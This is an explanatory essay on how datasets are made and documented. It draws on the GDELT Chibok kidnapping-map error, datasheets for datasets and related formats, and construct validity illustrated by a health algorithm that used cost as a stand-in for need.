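# Documenting and designing how data is made: datasheets, value-sensitive and participatory design, and feminist approaches in data science

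## How data gets made, and what it means to be accountable for it

A dataset is a collection of records arranged so that people or computers can search, count or learn from them. Somebody has to decide what counts as a record, where the records will come from, and which category or number each one gets. People who download the dataset usually see none of those decisions. Datasheets, value-sensitive design, participatory design and feminist approaches to data science are attempts to make the decisions visible, or to involve the people the data affects in making them.

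The steps in a data pipeline are, in rough order, deciding what to record and then collecting, cleaning, labelling, releasing and using the data. A label is the supposed right answer attached to a data item, such as "positive review" for a customer's comment or "kidnapping" for a news report. Machine-learning systems learn from labelled examples, and many statistics are just counts of labels, so a mistake about what a label stands for carries through into anything computed from it.

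In the spring of 2014 FiveThirtyEight, the data-journalism site founded by the statistician Nate Silver, made a mistake of this kind, and critics examined it in enough detail that we can follow the data from start to finish. On 14 April the militant group Boko Haram kidnapped 276 girls from their school in Chibok, in northern Nigeria. In early May the site ran a story by Mona Chalabi arguing that the raid was part of a worsening problem. The figures came from GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, a free database that software builds from news reports. Kidnappings in Nigeria had risen from two in 1983 to 3,608 in 2013, according to the passage quoted in The Dish's *An Effort To Eradicate Education, Ctd* (2014). On 13 May the site followed up with an animated map.

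Within three days, the editors added a note to the map conceding errors, "some of them fundamental to the analysis". Salon's *FiveThirtyEight issues brutally honest correction* (2014) printed the note in full. It concerns the map, which the editors said they should not have published, but the episode is remembered as a retraction of the first story. ROTEL's *Principle*, an open-textbook reprint of a chapter by the data scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein, describes it that way.

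### From a kidnapping to a row in a table

Political scientists made the earliest decisions, long before Chibok. Philip Schrodt and colleagues had written a scheme called CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), with 20 main categories and around 200 subcategories for what one political actor does to another. One of them covers abducting, hijacking and taking hostages. Schrodt (2013), one of the GDELT database's creators, explained in a conference talk titled *GDELT* that CAMEO was designed for studying mediation, and listed criminal activity among the subjects it lacked. A GDELT event record has a field for the act but none for the number of victims, their age or their sex. A raid that takes 276 schoolgirls and the abduction of a single engineer would ideally produce one event each. The ROTEL chapter mistakenly describes the 3,608 events as kidnappings of young women, when Chalabi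 had counted every Nigerian event in the category.

Reporters and editors unintentionally determined what GDELT could collect. Schrodt (2015) wrote in *Event data in forecasting models* that an incident can generate "anywhere from zero to hundreds of texts". The number depends heavily on whether a reporter hears of the incident, whether the area is safe to enter, what the censor allows and how rich the place is. GDELT's team also chose which outlets to include, and its selection changed over time. Its material from Agence France-Presse, the Associated Press and the Chinese agency Xinhua goes back to 1979, while BBC Monitoring starts in 2000 and Google News in about 2002. After 2002 the number of events in the database grows exponentially, which Schrodt attributed to the new sources and the growth of news on the web.

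Software did the cleaning and labelling. One program tidied the names of people and places. Another, TABARI, compared sentences with dictionaries of some 15,000 verb phrases and more than 30,000 noun phrases, and recorded an event wherever it found a match. Schrodt's talk includes the example of a 2007 New York Times sentence in which Iraqi leaders criticise Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants. TABARI turns it into two events, the criticism and the bombing. A separate program looked for a place name near the description of the act. If it found only a country, it entered the coordinates of that country's centre point, or centroid.

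Many machine-learning projects rely at this stage on data workers, people paid to collect, clean or label data, often through a contractor or an online platform. GDELT's dictionaries depended on human judgement, although nobody read the articles one by one. Converting the dictionaries from an older scheme to CAMEO took about three project-years of academic labour, and Schrodt complained that funders had little interest in paying for such work.

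The software also tried to remove duplicates by comparing the fields of the records, but it could miss some and count one kidnapping many times. If one article says "gunmen" seized students in Chibok and another says "Boko Haram" seized them in Borno state, the actors and places differ, so the software can keep both as separate events. A human coder would read both articles, see that they concern the same night and record one event. Schrodt pointed out in a 2015 paper that even light editing of a news-agency story can change the code a program gives it.

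More sources make the problem worse, and Chibok drew coverage from all over the world. The paper shows why with a probability calculation, simplified here. Suppose a program has a chance *c* of coding any one article about an incident correctly, and there are *n* articles. The chance of at least one correct event is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*, which soon levels off near 1, while the expected number of wrong events is *n*(1 − *c*), which keeps rising with *n*. If *c* is 0.8, roughly the precision Schrodt reports for a newer program than GDELT's, three articles already give a 99 per cent chance of a correct event, but a hundred articles give about twenty wrong ones.

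Later checks suggest that the errors can be large, though estimates differ. Hong, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database*, put the accuracy of key fields at only about 55 per cent and redundancy at as much as 20 per cent. Lecture slides from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln list 59,422 protests in India in 2016 in GDELT, against 9,600 and 8,500 in two other well-known databases. Redundancy of 20 per cent can't account for a sixfold gap. The rest may include both miscoded events and protests that the other two databases missed.

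Once the data was released, the decisions fell to whoever wrote the documentation. GDELT's *Data Format Codebook V 1.03* (2013) defines 58 fields, including the date, the two actors, the act, the coordinates and the number of articles mentioning the event. It also shows a gap in provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. Only events added from April 2013 onwards have a link to a source article, and each has just one, even if several articles mentioned the event. For most of the thirty years in Chalabi's chart, readers who doubted an event had no linked article to check.

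Chalabi made the last set of choices, which were simple. She selected the events in the abduction category located in Nigeria, then counted them by day and by year. This gave 151 kidnappings for 14 April 2014, as Daniel Solomon noted in OpenNews' *GDELT and the Problem of Decontextualized Data*. The second story mapped the events, and one of the places with the most events was in Kaduna state. Solomon identified it as the centroid, the default location for Nigerian events without a more precise one.

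### The missing sentence

GDELT had documented two of the things that went wrong. Its codebook explains that events matched only to a country are placed at that country's centroid, and it describes a field for filtering them out. It also warns that the volume of news varies over time and recommends dividing counts of mentions by some measure of the total. Chalabi had considered the growth of news too. The first story argued that the increase was too large to be explained by better reporting alone, and an update divided the kidnapping figures by GDELT's daily total. Solomon objected that this correction tells readers a lot about bias in international news but very little about kidnapping in Nigeria.

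GDELT's documentation lacked a plain account of what one row is. The codebook calls the rows events and gives the date each one "took place". The project's download page, *Querying, Analyzing and Downloading*, adds that an event seen before "will not be included again", which would lead most people to expect one row per kidnapping. The peace-research programme PeaceRep (2022) later explained that a GDELT event is a dated record of how software classified the content of a news story. Two lines beside the download link would have been enough to say this and to add that one kidnapping may produce many rows, while a kidnapping that no outlet reports produces none. Anyone who understood that would probably not have printed 3,608 as a number of kidnappings.

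Experts still describe what GDELT counts in different ways. Erin Simpson, a political scientist who had worked on GDELT's software and led the criticism on Twitter, said that it was counting news stories, and FiveThirtyEight adopted the phrase "media reports" in its note. That is closer but not exact, since one article can yield several events and several matching articles can be merged into one event. ONS, the United Kingdom's statistics office, examined the database in 2019 and described its entries as individual events that draw on many articles. D'Ignazio and Klein read the documentation and a related research paper, and concluded in the ROTEL chapter that GDELT was "counting events, but with an asterisk".

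There is some reason to doubt that a better sentence would have been read, because warnings were already easy to find. Beieler (2013), one of GDELT's architects, had blogged that the data was "messy and noisy" and prone to false positives. A month before the first story, Price and Gohdes (2014) noted in *Searching for Trends* that there was a lively public debate about the data's quality. In his slides, Schrodt advised colleagues never to fail to warn users about false positives, "even as they never fail to ignore this fact". But these warnings were in blog posts and slides, separate from the data, and OpenNews reports that Schrodt, Beieler and a third architect had cut their ties with the project in January 2014. I think the case for documentation survives only with the reservation that the map was published even though the codebook mentioned both the centroid and the growth of news.

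### What accountability asks for

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper about the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a four-step relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever is owed an explanation, whether a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

1. The actor, under some obligation to do so, gives an account that explains and justifies its conduct.
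2. The forum can question the actor about the account or the conduct.
3. The forum passes judgement.
4. The actor may face consequences.

Bovens treats judgement and consequences as a single stage, but insists that without possible consequences there is only a "non-committal provision of information". Consequences can include fines, bad publicity, or pressure from a third party, as when an ombudsman exposes a fault and leaves it to parliament to act.

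FiveThirtyEight came fairly close to this. Simpson and others questioned its stories in public and judged them harshly. The biostatistician Lumley (2014) passed on the line "It's not true just because it's on a goddamn map" in *One of the things social media is good for*. The site then explained its errors and apologised, and its reputation suffered somewhat. All four steps were present, although the obligation was informal and the forum was a loose crowd.

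On 7 May GDELT (2014) had recommended the first story on its blog as a "great timeline analysis". The line about events not being included again was still on the download page in a version that describes data from 2015. Yet GDELT was unusually transparent, since anybody could download the data and read the codebook. Transparency of this sort supplies material only for the first step because, as Bovens argues, no particular forum need scrutinise published information, and nobody has to answer for it.

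Bovens similarly distinguishes participation from accountability. Consulting people before a decision may make it more legitimate, but accountability concerns what an actor has already done, and consultation on its own involves no justification, judgement or consequences. This distinction matters for both direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Chalabi was a direct stakeholder in GDELT. People in Kaduna, whose state the map made to look like a centre of kidnapping, were indirect stakeholders, and attending an early design meeting would not by itself have given them any way to demand a correction.

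For each practice, we can ask which of the four steps the evidence supports. A study showing that dataset makers wrote more down is evidence of the first step. The later steps need other evidence, such as a customer refusing the data or a regulator ordering a change.

In datasheets and the documents modelled on them, a dataset's makers answer set questions about where it came from, what it contains and what it is fit for. Value-sensitive design has designers study the values a system affects while they are still building it, and participatory design gives the people affected a part in the decisions. People who take feminist and justice-based approaches examine who holds power over data and try to move some of that power to the communities the data describes. The evidence on these approaches comes from experiments with engineers, counts of published documentation, case reports, the histories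 of faulty datasets, disclosure laws, and interviews. In one interview study, *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) found that participation in commercial AI labs gave participants no decision-making power.

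## Datasheets and the documents that followed them

GDELT's codebook defined 58 fields without plainly stating what one row stood for. In March 2018, four years after the kidnapping map, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and six colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018). The paper proposed that whoever makes a machine-learning dataset should answer a list of questions in a datasheet and release it with the data. The first question about a dataset's contents is what its instances represent, an instance being a row, a photograph or any other single item. Answering it might have exposed the omission in GDELT's codebook. The paper's final version appeared in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2021.

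### The analogy and the questions

The name "datasheet" comes from electronics, where a component such as a capacitor is sold with a document listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a January 2020 version of "Datasheets for Datasets", Gebru and colleagues explained that engineers need datasheets because real capacitors differ from the idealised mathematical model they all share, and whether a difference matters depends on the circuit. Whether a dataset's quirks matter likewise depends on its use. For example, GDELT's default centre points don't affect a count by country, but they badly distort a map of towns.

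The comparison is weaker when it comes to checking. Component manufacturers work to international standards that specify the tests, so a buyer can repeat a measurement, while a dataset's makers only describe what they did. The 2020 version states that a datasheet does not verify a dataset's composition. A datasheet also does not demonstrate construct validity, which means that the labels measure what they are named after.

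That version also drew a parallel with drug trials, where participants must give consent and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence before a trial starts. The final version keeps only the comparison with electronics. This comparison involves a weaker check on the producer, because a drug regulator can refuse permission, while the buyer of a capacitor can only buy a different one.

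Gebru and colleagues wrote for the people who create datasets and the people who use them. They expected that policy makers, journalists and the people described in the data might also find datasheets valuable. A datasheet's questions fall into seven groups, which roughly follow the order of the work on a dataset.

| Group | Some of its questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the makers create the dataset, and who funded it? |
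| Composition | What does each instance represent? If the data is a sample, what is it a sample of? Does it contain errors or duplicates? Could someone identify individuals from it? |
| Collection process | Who collected the data, and what did they earn? Did the people concerned consent, and can they withdraw? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What did the makers remove or change? Did they keep the raw data? |
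| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | Who will receive the data, and under what licence? |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the dataset? Is there a list of errors? What happens to old versions? |

The final version has fifty questions, plus an invitation in each group to add comments. Fifteen questions concern composition and eleven concern collection, but only three concern cleaning and labelling, which is few for a stage that can determine what a dataset means. The 2020 version also included a question about the computing, money and energy used in collection, which was later dropped. The question about pay remains, and it is unusual in technical documentation because it draws attention to data workers. Questions about consent and privacy apply only to datasets that relate to people, but "Datasheets for Datasets" recommends interpreting this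 broadly, to include any text that a person wrote.

The list of questions changed a good deal over about two years. Gebru and colleagues first tested it by writing datasheets for two well-known datasets made by other people. They then gave it to product teams at two large American technology companies to see where it failed. An early draft had a section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", which the teams tended to leave unanswered. They were more likely to answer the same questions when these appeared alongside practical ones about each stage, so Gebru and colleagues removed the section and moved its questions into the others. They give no counts of answers before and after. Still, the result is easy to believe, since an engineer who has just described where some photographs came from can more easily explain whether the people in them agreed.

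On lawyers' advice, the authors also replaced a draft question, which asked whether a dataset complied with regulations, with factual questions that bear on compliance. A company filling in a datasheet therefore records whether individuals are identifiable and whether they consented, but never has to declare that it obeys the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A regulator or journalist can work from those facts, although the company has made no legal claim that anyone could hold it to.

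The questions were also reworded to discourage yes-or-no answers. Many still begin with "Is there" or "Was any", followed by a request for a description, so a bare "No" remains possible.

### A datasheet for film reviews

The paper's worked example is a datasheet for the polarity dataset, a collection of film reviews that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University made for research on sentiment. Researchers use it to train and test software that decides whether a piece of writing is favourable. Gebru and colleagues picked it partly because Pang and Lee had documented it unusually well, so datasheets for most other datasets would presumably have more blanks.

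The example in *Datasheets for Datasets* describes version 2.0 of a film review dataset, which contains 2,000 reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The reviews were posted to a newsgroup, an early kind of online discussion forum, and collected from an archive on the film site IMDb. No author has more than forty reviews, so a few prolific critics can't dominate the collection. Nobody tested whether the sample is representative.

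The most useful answer explains how the reviews were labelled. A program searched each review for a star rating, converted it into a label and deleted the rating from the text. On a five-star scale, four stars or more meant positive and two or fewer meant negative. On a four-star scale, the cut-offs were three or more and one or fewer. The program discarded reviews with ratings in between.

A careful user can tell from the datasheet that the dataset contains no lukewarm reviews, so a high score on it is no evidence that software trained on it can handle them. The rule also treats the two rating scales inconsistently. It counts two stars out of five (40 per cent) as negative but excludes one and a half out of four (37.5 per cent), which is a lower rating. The datasheet adds that the program reading the ratings sometimes missed half stars, so it could have read one and a half stars as one and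 included the review as negative.

Five answers in the groups on composition and collection read "Unknown to the authors of the datasheet". Gebru and colleagues could not find out:

- whether the data contained anything confidential
- what tools the makers used to collect it, and how they checked them
- who did the collecting and what they were paid
- when they did it
- whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the project

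These blanks are informative too. Someone studying how film criticism changed over time would know to establish the dates first, and someone who needs proof of ethical review would know to write to Cornell. In ordinary documentation, readers can't tell whether a missing fact was never recorded or never considered. The wording also makes clear only that the datasheet's writers lacked the answers, which Pang and Lee may well know.

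A paper listed among the datasheet's sources could have partly filled one of the blanks. *A Sentimental Education* (Pang and Lee, 2004) states that 312 people wrote the reviews, all before 2002. The datasheet also dates version 2.0 to 2014, probably a slip for 2004, since Pang and Lee were using that version by then.

More interestingly, the datasheet doesn't mention that the dataset's makers relabelled some reviews. Skeptric's *Thumbs Up?* (2023), a programming blog post that re-analyses version 1.1, reprints a log of changes that comes with the download. After removing fourteen incomplete or non-English reviews, the makers switched the labels of eleven others, going by "Nathan's judgement when he read the review". Five three-star reviews went from positive to negative, including one that said "Pretty good, bring a friend". Another of the five gave Woody Allen's *Celebrity* three stars out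 of four. It is positive by the datasheet's rule, and skeptric considered the new label a mistake.

Eleven reviews out of 1,386 is under one per cent, too few to change many results. But the datasheet describes an automatic process, and in this version a person had overruled it. The three questions on cleaning and labelling would not have revealed Nathan's involvement, because they cover what the makers did to the data, whether they kept the raw version and whether they released their software. The question about who took part is in the section on collection, where the answer was "Unknown".

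The blogger could check the label only because Pang and Lee had saved the roughly 27,000 original web pages. The IMDb archive those pages came from no longer exists. According to the datasheet, the raw data survives, but the dataset is hosted on Pang's web page at Cornell with no second archive, which matters to anyone planning to depend on it.

The datasheet openly states that nobody told the reviewers their posts would go into a dataset or asked for their consent, and that the raw version retains their names and email addresses. It also describes the risk of harm as minimal because the posts were already public. Readers can use the disclosed facts to challenge that judgement.

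### Why writing and reading should help

There are two separate arguments that datasheets lead to better data. The first is that writing a datasheet improves the dataset. Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read the questions on composition and collection before they gather any data, and to answer them afterwards. Someone planning to copy posts from a forum would then reach the question on consent, realize they had no good answer, and change the plan.

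The questions can improve a dataset only if they come early enough and point to something its maker had overlooked. The person answering also needs the authority to change course, and the change has to be affordable. A junior engineer who fills in the form a week before release can describe the dataset but can't do much to improve it. GDELT's makers already knew about the false positives, and more reflection would not have paid for better dictionaries.

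The second argument for datasheets is that reading one helps people judge whether a dataset suits their purpose. The 2020 version of "Datasheets for Datasets" included a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 news photographs for testing face recognition. The datasheet cites a later study in which crowdworkers judged 77.5 per cent of the people to be male, 83.5 per cent to be White, and only 1.57 per cent to be 20 or younger. A company building a system for schools could quickly see from these figures that it needed other data.

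For a datasheet to help users, the dataset's makers must know the answers to its questions and give them honestly. Users must then find the datasheet, read it and work out what it implies for their own task. If it reveals a fault, they also need an alternative dataset or a way to compensate, and a reason to take the trouble. With the Chibok map, the process failed at the users' stage, even though GDELT had a codebook. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether engineers who receive a datasheet notice more problems in the data.

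Either argument can hold without the other. A company might fill in a datasheet, fix its dataset as a result and keep the document private. This would improve the data but leave outsiders with no account to question. Outsiders wrote the polarity datasheet long after the dataset's release, so it could not have influenced how Pang and Lee worked, and any good it does must come through its readers.

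Gebru and colleagues acknowledge several limits of datasheets. Dataset makers cannot foresee every use of a dataset. Finding a bias often requires knowing the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in the data, which the makers may not have collected out of respect for people's privacy. Many datasets consist of material copied from websites, and their makers have no practical way to ask for consent.

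Datasets that change are also awkward to document. "Datasheets for Datasets" recommends a new datasheet for each new version if new versions are infrequent, but a constant stream of data needs different questions. In 2020, the paper suggested recording the number of instances per second instead of the total.

Writing a datasheet always takes time, even if it saves some later by answering questions that users would otherwise send in one by one. "Datasheets for Datasets" anticipated that companies would have to change their routines and incentives to make room for this work. The 2020 version mentioned another deterrent, that a candid answer can expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. The final version omits that sentence, though the problem presumably remains. It most weakens the reading argument, because the facts a company's lawyers would most like to leave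 out are often the ones an outside forum would need.

Gebru and colleagues oppose having software write datasheets, though it is the obvious way to reduce the work. They argue that automation is convenient but defeats the aim of making creators reflect on what they are doing. In the 2020 version, they add that working by hand gives creators the opportunity to change the process as they go.

This objection depends entirely on the first argument. If datasheets helped only their readers, it wouldn't matter who or what wrote an accurate one. Writing the polarity datasheet meant compiling answers from a handful of public documents, a task language models can now attempt. Appel (2025) takes a middle position in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*. Fully automated documentation often introduces errors and biases, so Appel prefers interactive tools that prompt a human writer,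 but would still rather have poor documentation than none.

Generating the answers with a program seems reasonable for old datasets whose makers have moved on, but a plausible guess is worse than "Unknown". If a program had supplied a plausible date for the collection of the film reviews, nobody would have known to check it. The original objection still applies to new datasets, because generating the answers removes the one occasion when the maker was supposed to stop and think.

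### Narrower, shorter and machine-readable documents

Several groups were working on the same problem at about the same time. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) introduced the data statement, a document for datasets of text and speech. It reflects Emily Bender's background in linguistics. A datasheet might record that some reviews are in English, but a data statement has to specify which variety of English, who the speakers or writers were, and whether they were talking spontaneously or carefully editing their words for strangers.

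A data statement also describes the annotators, the people who assign the labels, including their native language and social background, because they may judge what counts as rude or sarcastic differently from the speakers. A data statement for the film reviews would have included information about Nathan.

The first version of the data statement had little on licences, upkeep or consent. Bender and Friedman have since revised it twice with the linguist Angelina McMillan-Major, adding sections on preprocessing, limitations and ethical review, which brought it closer to a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues suggest that makers of language datasets include the data statement's questions in their datasheets.

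Holland, Hosny and colleagues proposed the Dataset Nutrition Label in 2018, modeling it on the nutrition labels on packaged food. It is for people choosing between datasets who will not read a long document about each. The first version combined a short description with charts that software generated from the data, showing, for example, the distribution of each variable and the proportion of missing values.

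Computed figures have the advantage that a dataset's makers can't slant them, but the figures don't explain the patterns they show. A label for GDELT would have shown the number of events rising sharply after 2002 without indicating that new sources were part of the cause. The second version of the label, in 2020, included some of the datasheet's questions and was organised around intended uses, with alerts about known problems.

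Google's researchers began with a data card, which Gebru and colleagues call a lightweight datasheet, for the Open Images collection of photographs. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed the idea in *Data Cards*, mainly by adding layers. A card opens with facts any reader can understand, continues with technical detail, and ends with the reasoning behind particular decisions, so a manager can stop early and an engineer can keep reading. Teams choose the content to suit the dataset and its readers. This makes a card easier to fit into a company's routine, but it also makes it easier to omit an uncomfortable question, because readers have no fixed list to check the card against.

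Other documents describe what people build from data. A model card, a format proposed at Google, describes a trained model, and one of its nine sections covers the training data. IBM's factsheets describe a whole AI service and record whether its datasets have datasheets. Most users today probably encounter this kind of documentation as a dataset card, a shorter structured description shown beside a dataset on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face.

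These documents are mainly for people to read. In *Datasheets for Datasets* the answers are free text, so a researcher who wants every speech dataset collected after 2020 under an open licence has to open the documents one at a time. Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons maintains, puts each answer into a named field that software can search. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) divides version 1.1 into ten core fields, such as name, creator and licence, and twenty "responsible AI" fields. Hugging Face and other large platforms support the format, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, now requires it for dataset submissions.

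Many of the twenty fields correspond to questions in a datasheet, such as those about the collection period, suitable uses and limitations. Some go further, covering how the makers filled in missing values and how they turned annotators' raw answers into final labels, which is more than the datasheet's three questions on that stage require. A core field flags a dataset as live if its contents keep changing, which at least warns users about the kind of data that Gebru and colleagues found awkward.

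The responsible-AI vocabulary, as MLCommons first published it in 2024, also left out separate fields for consent and workers' pay. Dataset makers can mention either in a broader field, but nothing prompts them to, and users have no dedicated field to search for datasets whose subjects consented.

People can disagree about what belongs in a named field. Arda and colleagues had 22 volunteers check entries for about a hundred dataset papers. On the field for the publisher, agreement was slightly worse than chance, because some volunteers took it to mean the website hosting the data, some the conference, and others the authors' university.

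Croissant also bears on the dispute about automation, because platforms can generate some of its entries but not others. They can take structural entries, such as file types and column names, directly from the files, and makers would have learned nothing by typing these out. The files don't show why somebody collected the data or what it should not be used for. Arda and colleagues treat leaving a field empty when a paper doesn't give the information as just as important as filling it correctly, so the machine-readable format keeps the marked blank.

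### Security questions and a draft standard

The original fifty questions assume that the dangers in a dataset come from its makers' choices or its users' mistakes. They leave out deliberate sabotage. In a poisoning attack, somebody slips altered records into the training data so that a system trained on it misbehaves. Appel proposes four additional questions, placed in the existing groups:

1. Under motivation, does the dataset's purpose put it at greater risk of attack, as it might in finance or policing?
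2. Under preprocessing, did the makers take measures against attacks, such as screening the data for tampering?
3. Under uses, is there a list of known successful attacks on the dataset?
4. Under maintenance, will there be security updates?

The third is probably the most valuable, because users have few other ways to learn about events after release. It is also the hardest to keep up to date. Appel acknowledges that public answers could help attackers choose a target or a method, and that whoever fills in the form may lack the information and give incomplete or even false answers. Nobody has shown yet that the questions make data safer. Appel suggests testing this by having only some teams in a company use them, then attacking the systems of teams that did and didn't use them in the same way and comparing the damage.

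Several organisations have been trying to agree on a common form. The Partnership on AI, a body with members from industry and civil society, began combining datasheets, model cards and factsheets into industry-wide guidance. A newer effort comes from a consortium run by NIST, the US standards institute. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, describe its "Zero Draft" of September 2025, which has one template for datasets and another for models. Workshops and small writing teams prepare the text, and the consortium intends to pass it on to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization.

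A standard would give buyers and regulators something definite to require. It would also make datasheets for datasets more like the electronics datasheets they were modeled on. The resemblance would be limited to the document itself, because standardizing how data is described doesn't test whether the description is true.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz worry that templates written by committee fall behind such a fast-moving field, so they propose regularly comparing the draft template with what developers actually write. They downloaded nearly 1.6 million description files for models on Hugging Face and measured how closely the headings and vocabulary matched the template.

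This would be a sensible way to discover topics that the committee had missed. It is a riskier guide to what the template should contain, because by "best practices" they mean common ones. Developers rarely volunteer what they paid their annotators or whether anybody consented. A template revised to follow their habits could lose those questions first, even though developers' silence is a large part of the reason for asking them.

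## Documenting how labels and scores are calculated

Dataset makers can answer every question about pay and consent and still leave out the most important decision, which is how they turned what they collected into a label or a score. The United Kingdom's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's income by adding up the wages received in each monthly period, counted from the date the person applied. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. Both payments were real, and even a full description of where the wage data came from would not have revealed the fault, which was in the rule for adding up the payments.

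Jacobs and Wallach (2019) take this case from Human Rights Watch in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many of the harms people blame on biased systems come from a mismatch between what somebody wanted to measure and what they measured. They describe this mismatch using terms from the social sciences.

### Constructs and the rules that stand in for them

A construct is something that people want to measure but can't observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. An operationalisation is the rule that turns observations into a number or category representing the construct. If *s* is a person's socioeconomic status and *i* is their income, the simplest operationalisation is *s* = *i*. This rule gives low status to an artist with a large inheritance and few sales. Using recorded income for *i* also assumes that the records measure income without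 error, which was the assumption that failed in Universal Credit.

Construct validity is the extent to which the resulting numbers are meaningful and useful as measurements of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects:

1. Face validity: do the numbers look plausible?
2. Content validity: does the rule cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else?
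3. Convergent validity: do the numbers agree with other measures that researchers have already validated?
4. Discriminant validity: do they track some other construct that they shouldn't?
5. Predictive validity: do they predict related facts that played no part in the rule?
6. Hypothesis validity: do they support interesting hypotheses about the construct?
7. Consequential validity: what happens when people use the numbers?

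Scores should also be reliable, so that a person who hasn't changed gets about the same score twice. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, but anyone's teaching is unlikely to change that much in a year.

Computer scientists mostly check how well a model predicts the label for cases it has not seen. A model can easily pass this check even when the label is a poor measure of the construct.

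### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had the algorithm's inputs and scores, along with the later costs and health of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

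The algorithm used a patient's total medical cost over a year as the label for the construct, the need for care. It predicted that cost from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race.

The algorithm did well on the usual check, since Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, for example $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses is itself an operationalisation, and it misses any illness that no doctor has found.

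The gap comes from choosing cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients costs $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to get, and that discrimination and mistrust also contribute. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

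The shortfall of Black patients above the automatic threshold appears only when patients are compared by how ill they are. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of the group above the threshold, more than their 12 per cent share of the sample, so a simple count would not have exposed the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent.

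They then trained three new algorithms on the same patients, with the same inputs and method but different labels. The table describes the patients that each algorithm placed in its top 3 per cent.

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
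| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

An account of how the hospital collected its data would be the same for all three rows, yet the choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. Even the third algorithm fell well short of 46.5 per cent, presumably because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm can only predict.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. Some of that reduction was to be expected, because the new label included illness, which is also what the comparison measured. When the study appeared, the change was still only planned for a future version.

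Optum, the company behind the algorithm, called the conclusions "misleading", saying that health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients, Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The hospital's enrolment figures give this only slight support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among people with similar scores would have made that 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 per cent.

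The label was already public. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement between measures that share a flawed proxy gives a false sense of security, and the actuaries' comparison had the same weakness. The industry would have learned nothing new from a form that listed the label as total cost. It would have been more useful to document that cost was standing in for need, why anyone believed it could, and whether the two diverged for any group of patients.

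### Five annotators and one comment

The health algorithm's label came from insurance claims. Many other labels come from people's opinions, and the rule that combines several opinions into a single label also needs to be documented.

Suppose five annotators judge whether an online comment is offensive. The two who belong to the group the comment targets say yes, and the other three say no. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the mean is 0.4.

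| Rule | What the dataset's users see |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not offensive |
| Offensive if the mean is at least 0.4 | Offensive |
| Offensive if the mean is above 0.4 | Not offensive |
| Report each group separately | Targeted group: 2 of 2 say offensive. Others: 0 of 3 |
| Discard comments that divide the annotators | Nothing |

The five answers are the same in every row. A user who sees only "not offensive" can't tell this comment from one that nobody minded. Publishing the mean helps a little, but any of ten pairs of objectors would give 0.4, and only one of those pairs is the two people from the targeted group.

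Hiring more annotators would not solve this, because the label depends on who is recruited as well as on the comment. If everyone in the targeted group finds the comment offensive and nobody else does, the mean approaches the group's share of the workforce as the panel grows. If the group makes up a tenth of the workforce, the mean settles near 0.1, and both majority vote and the 0.4 threshold label the comment "not offensive" with high confidence.

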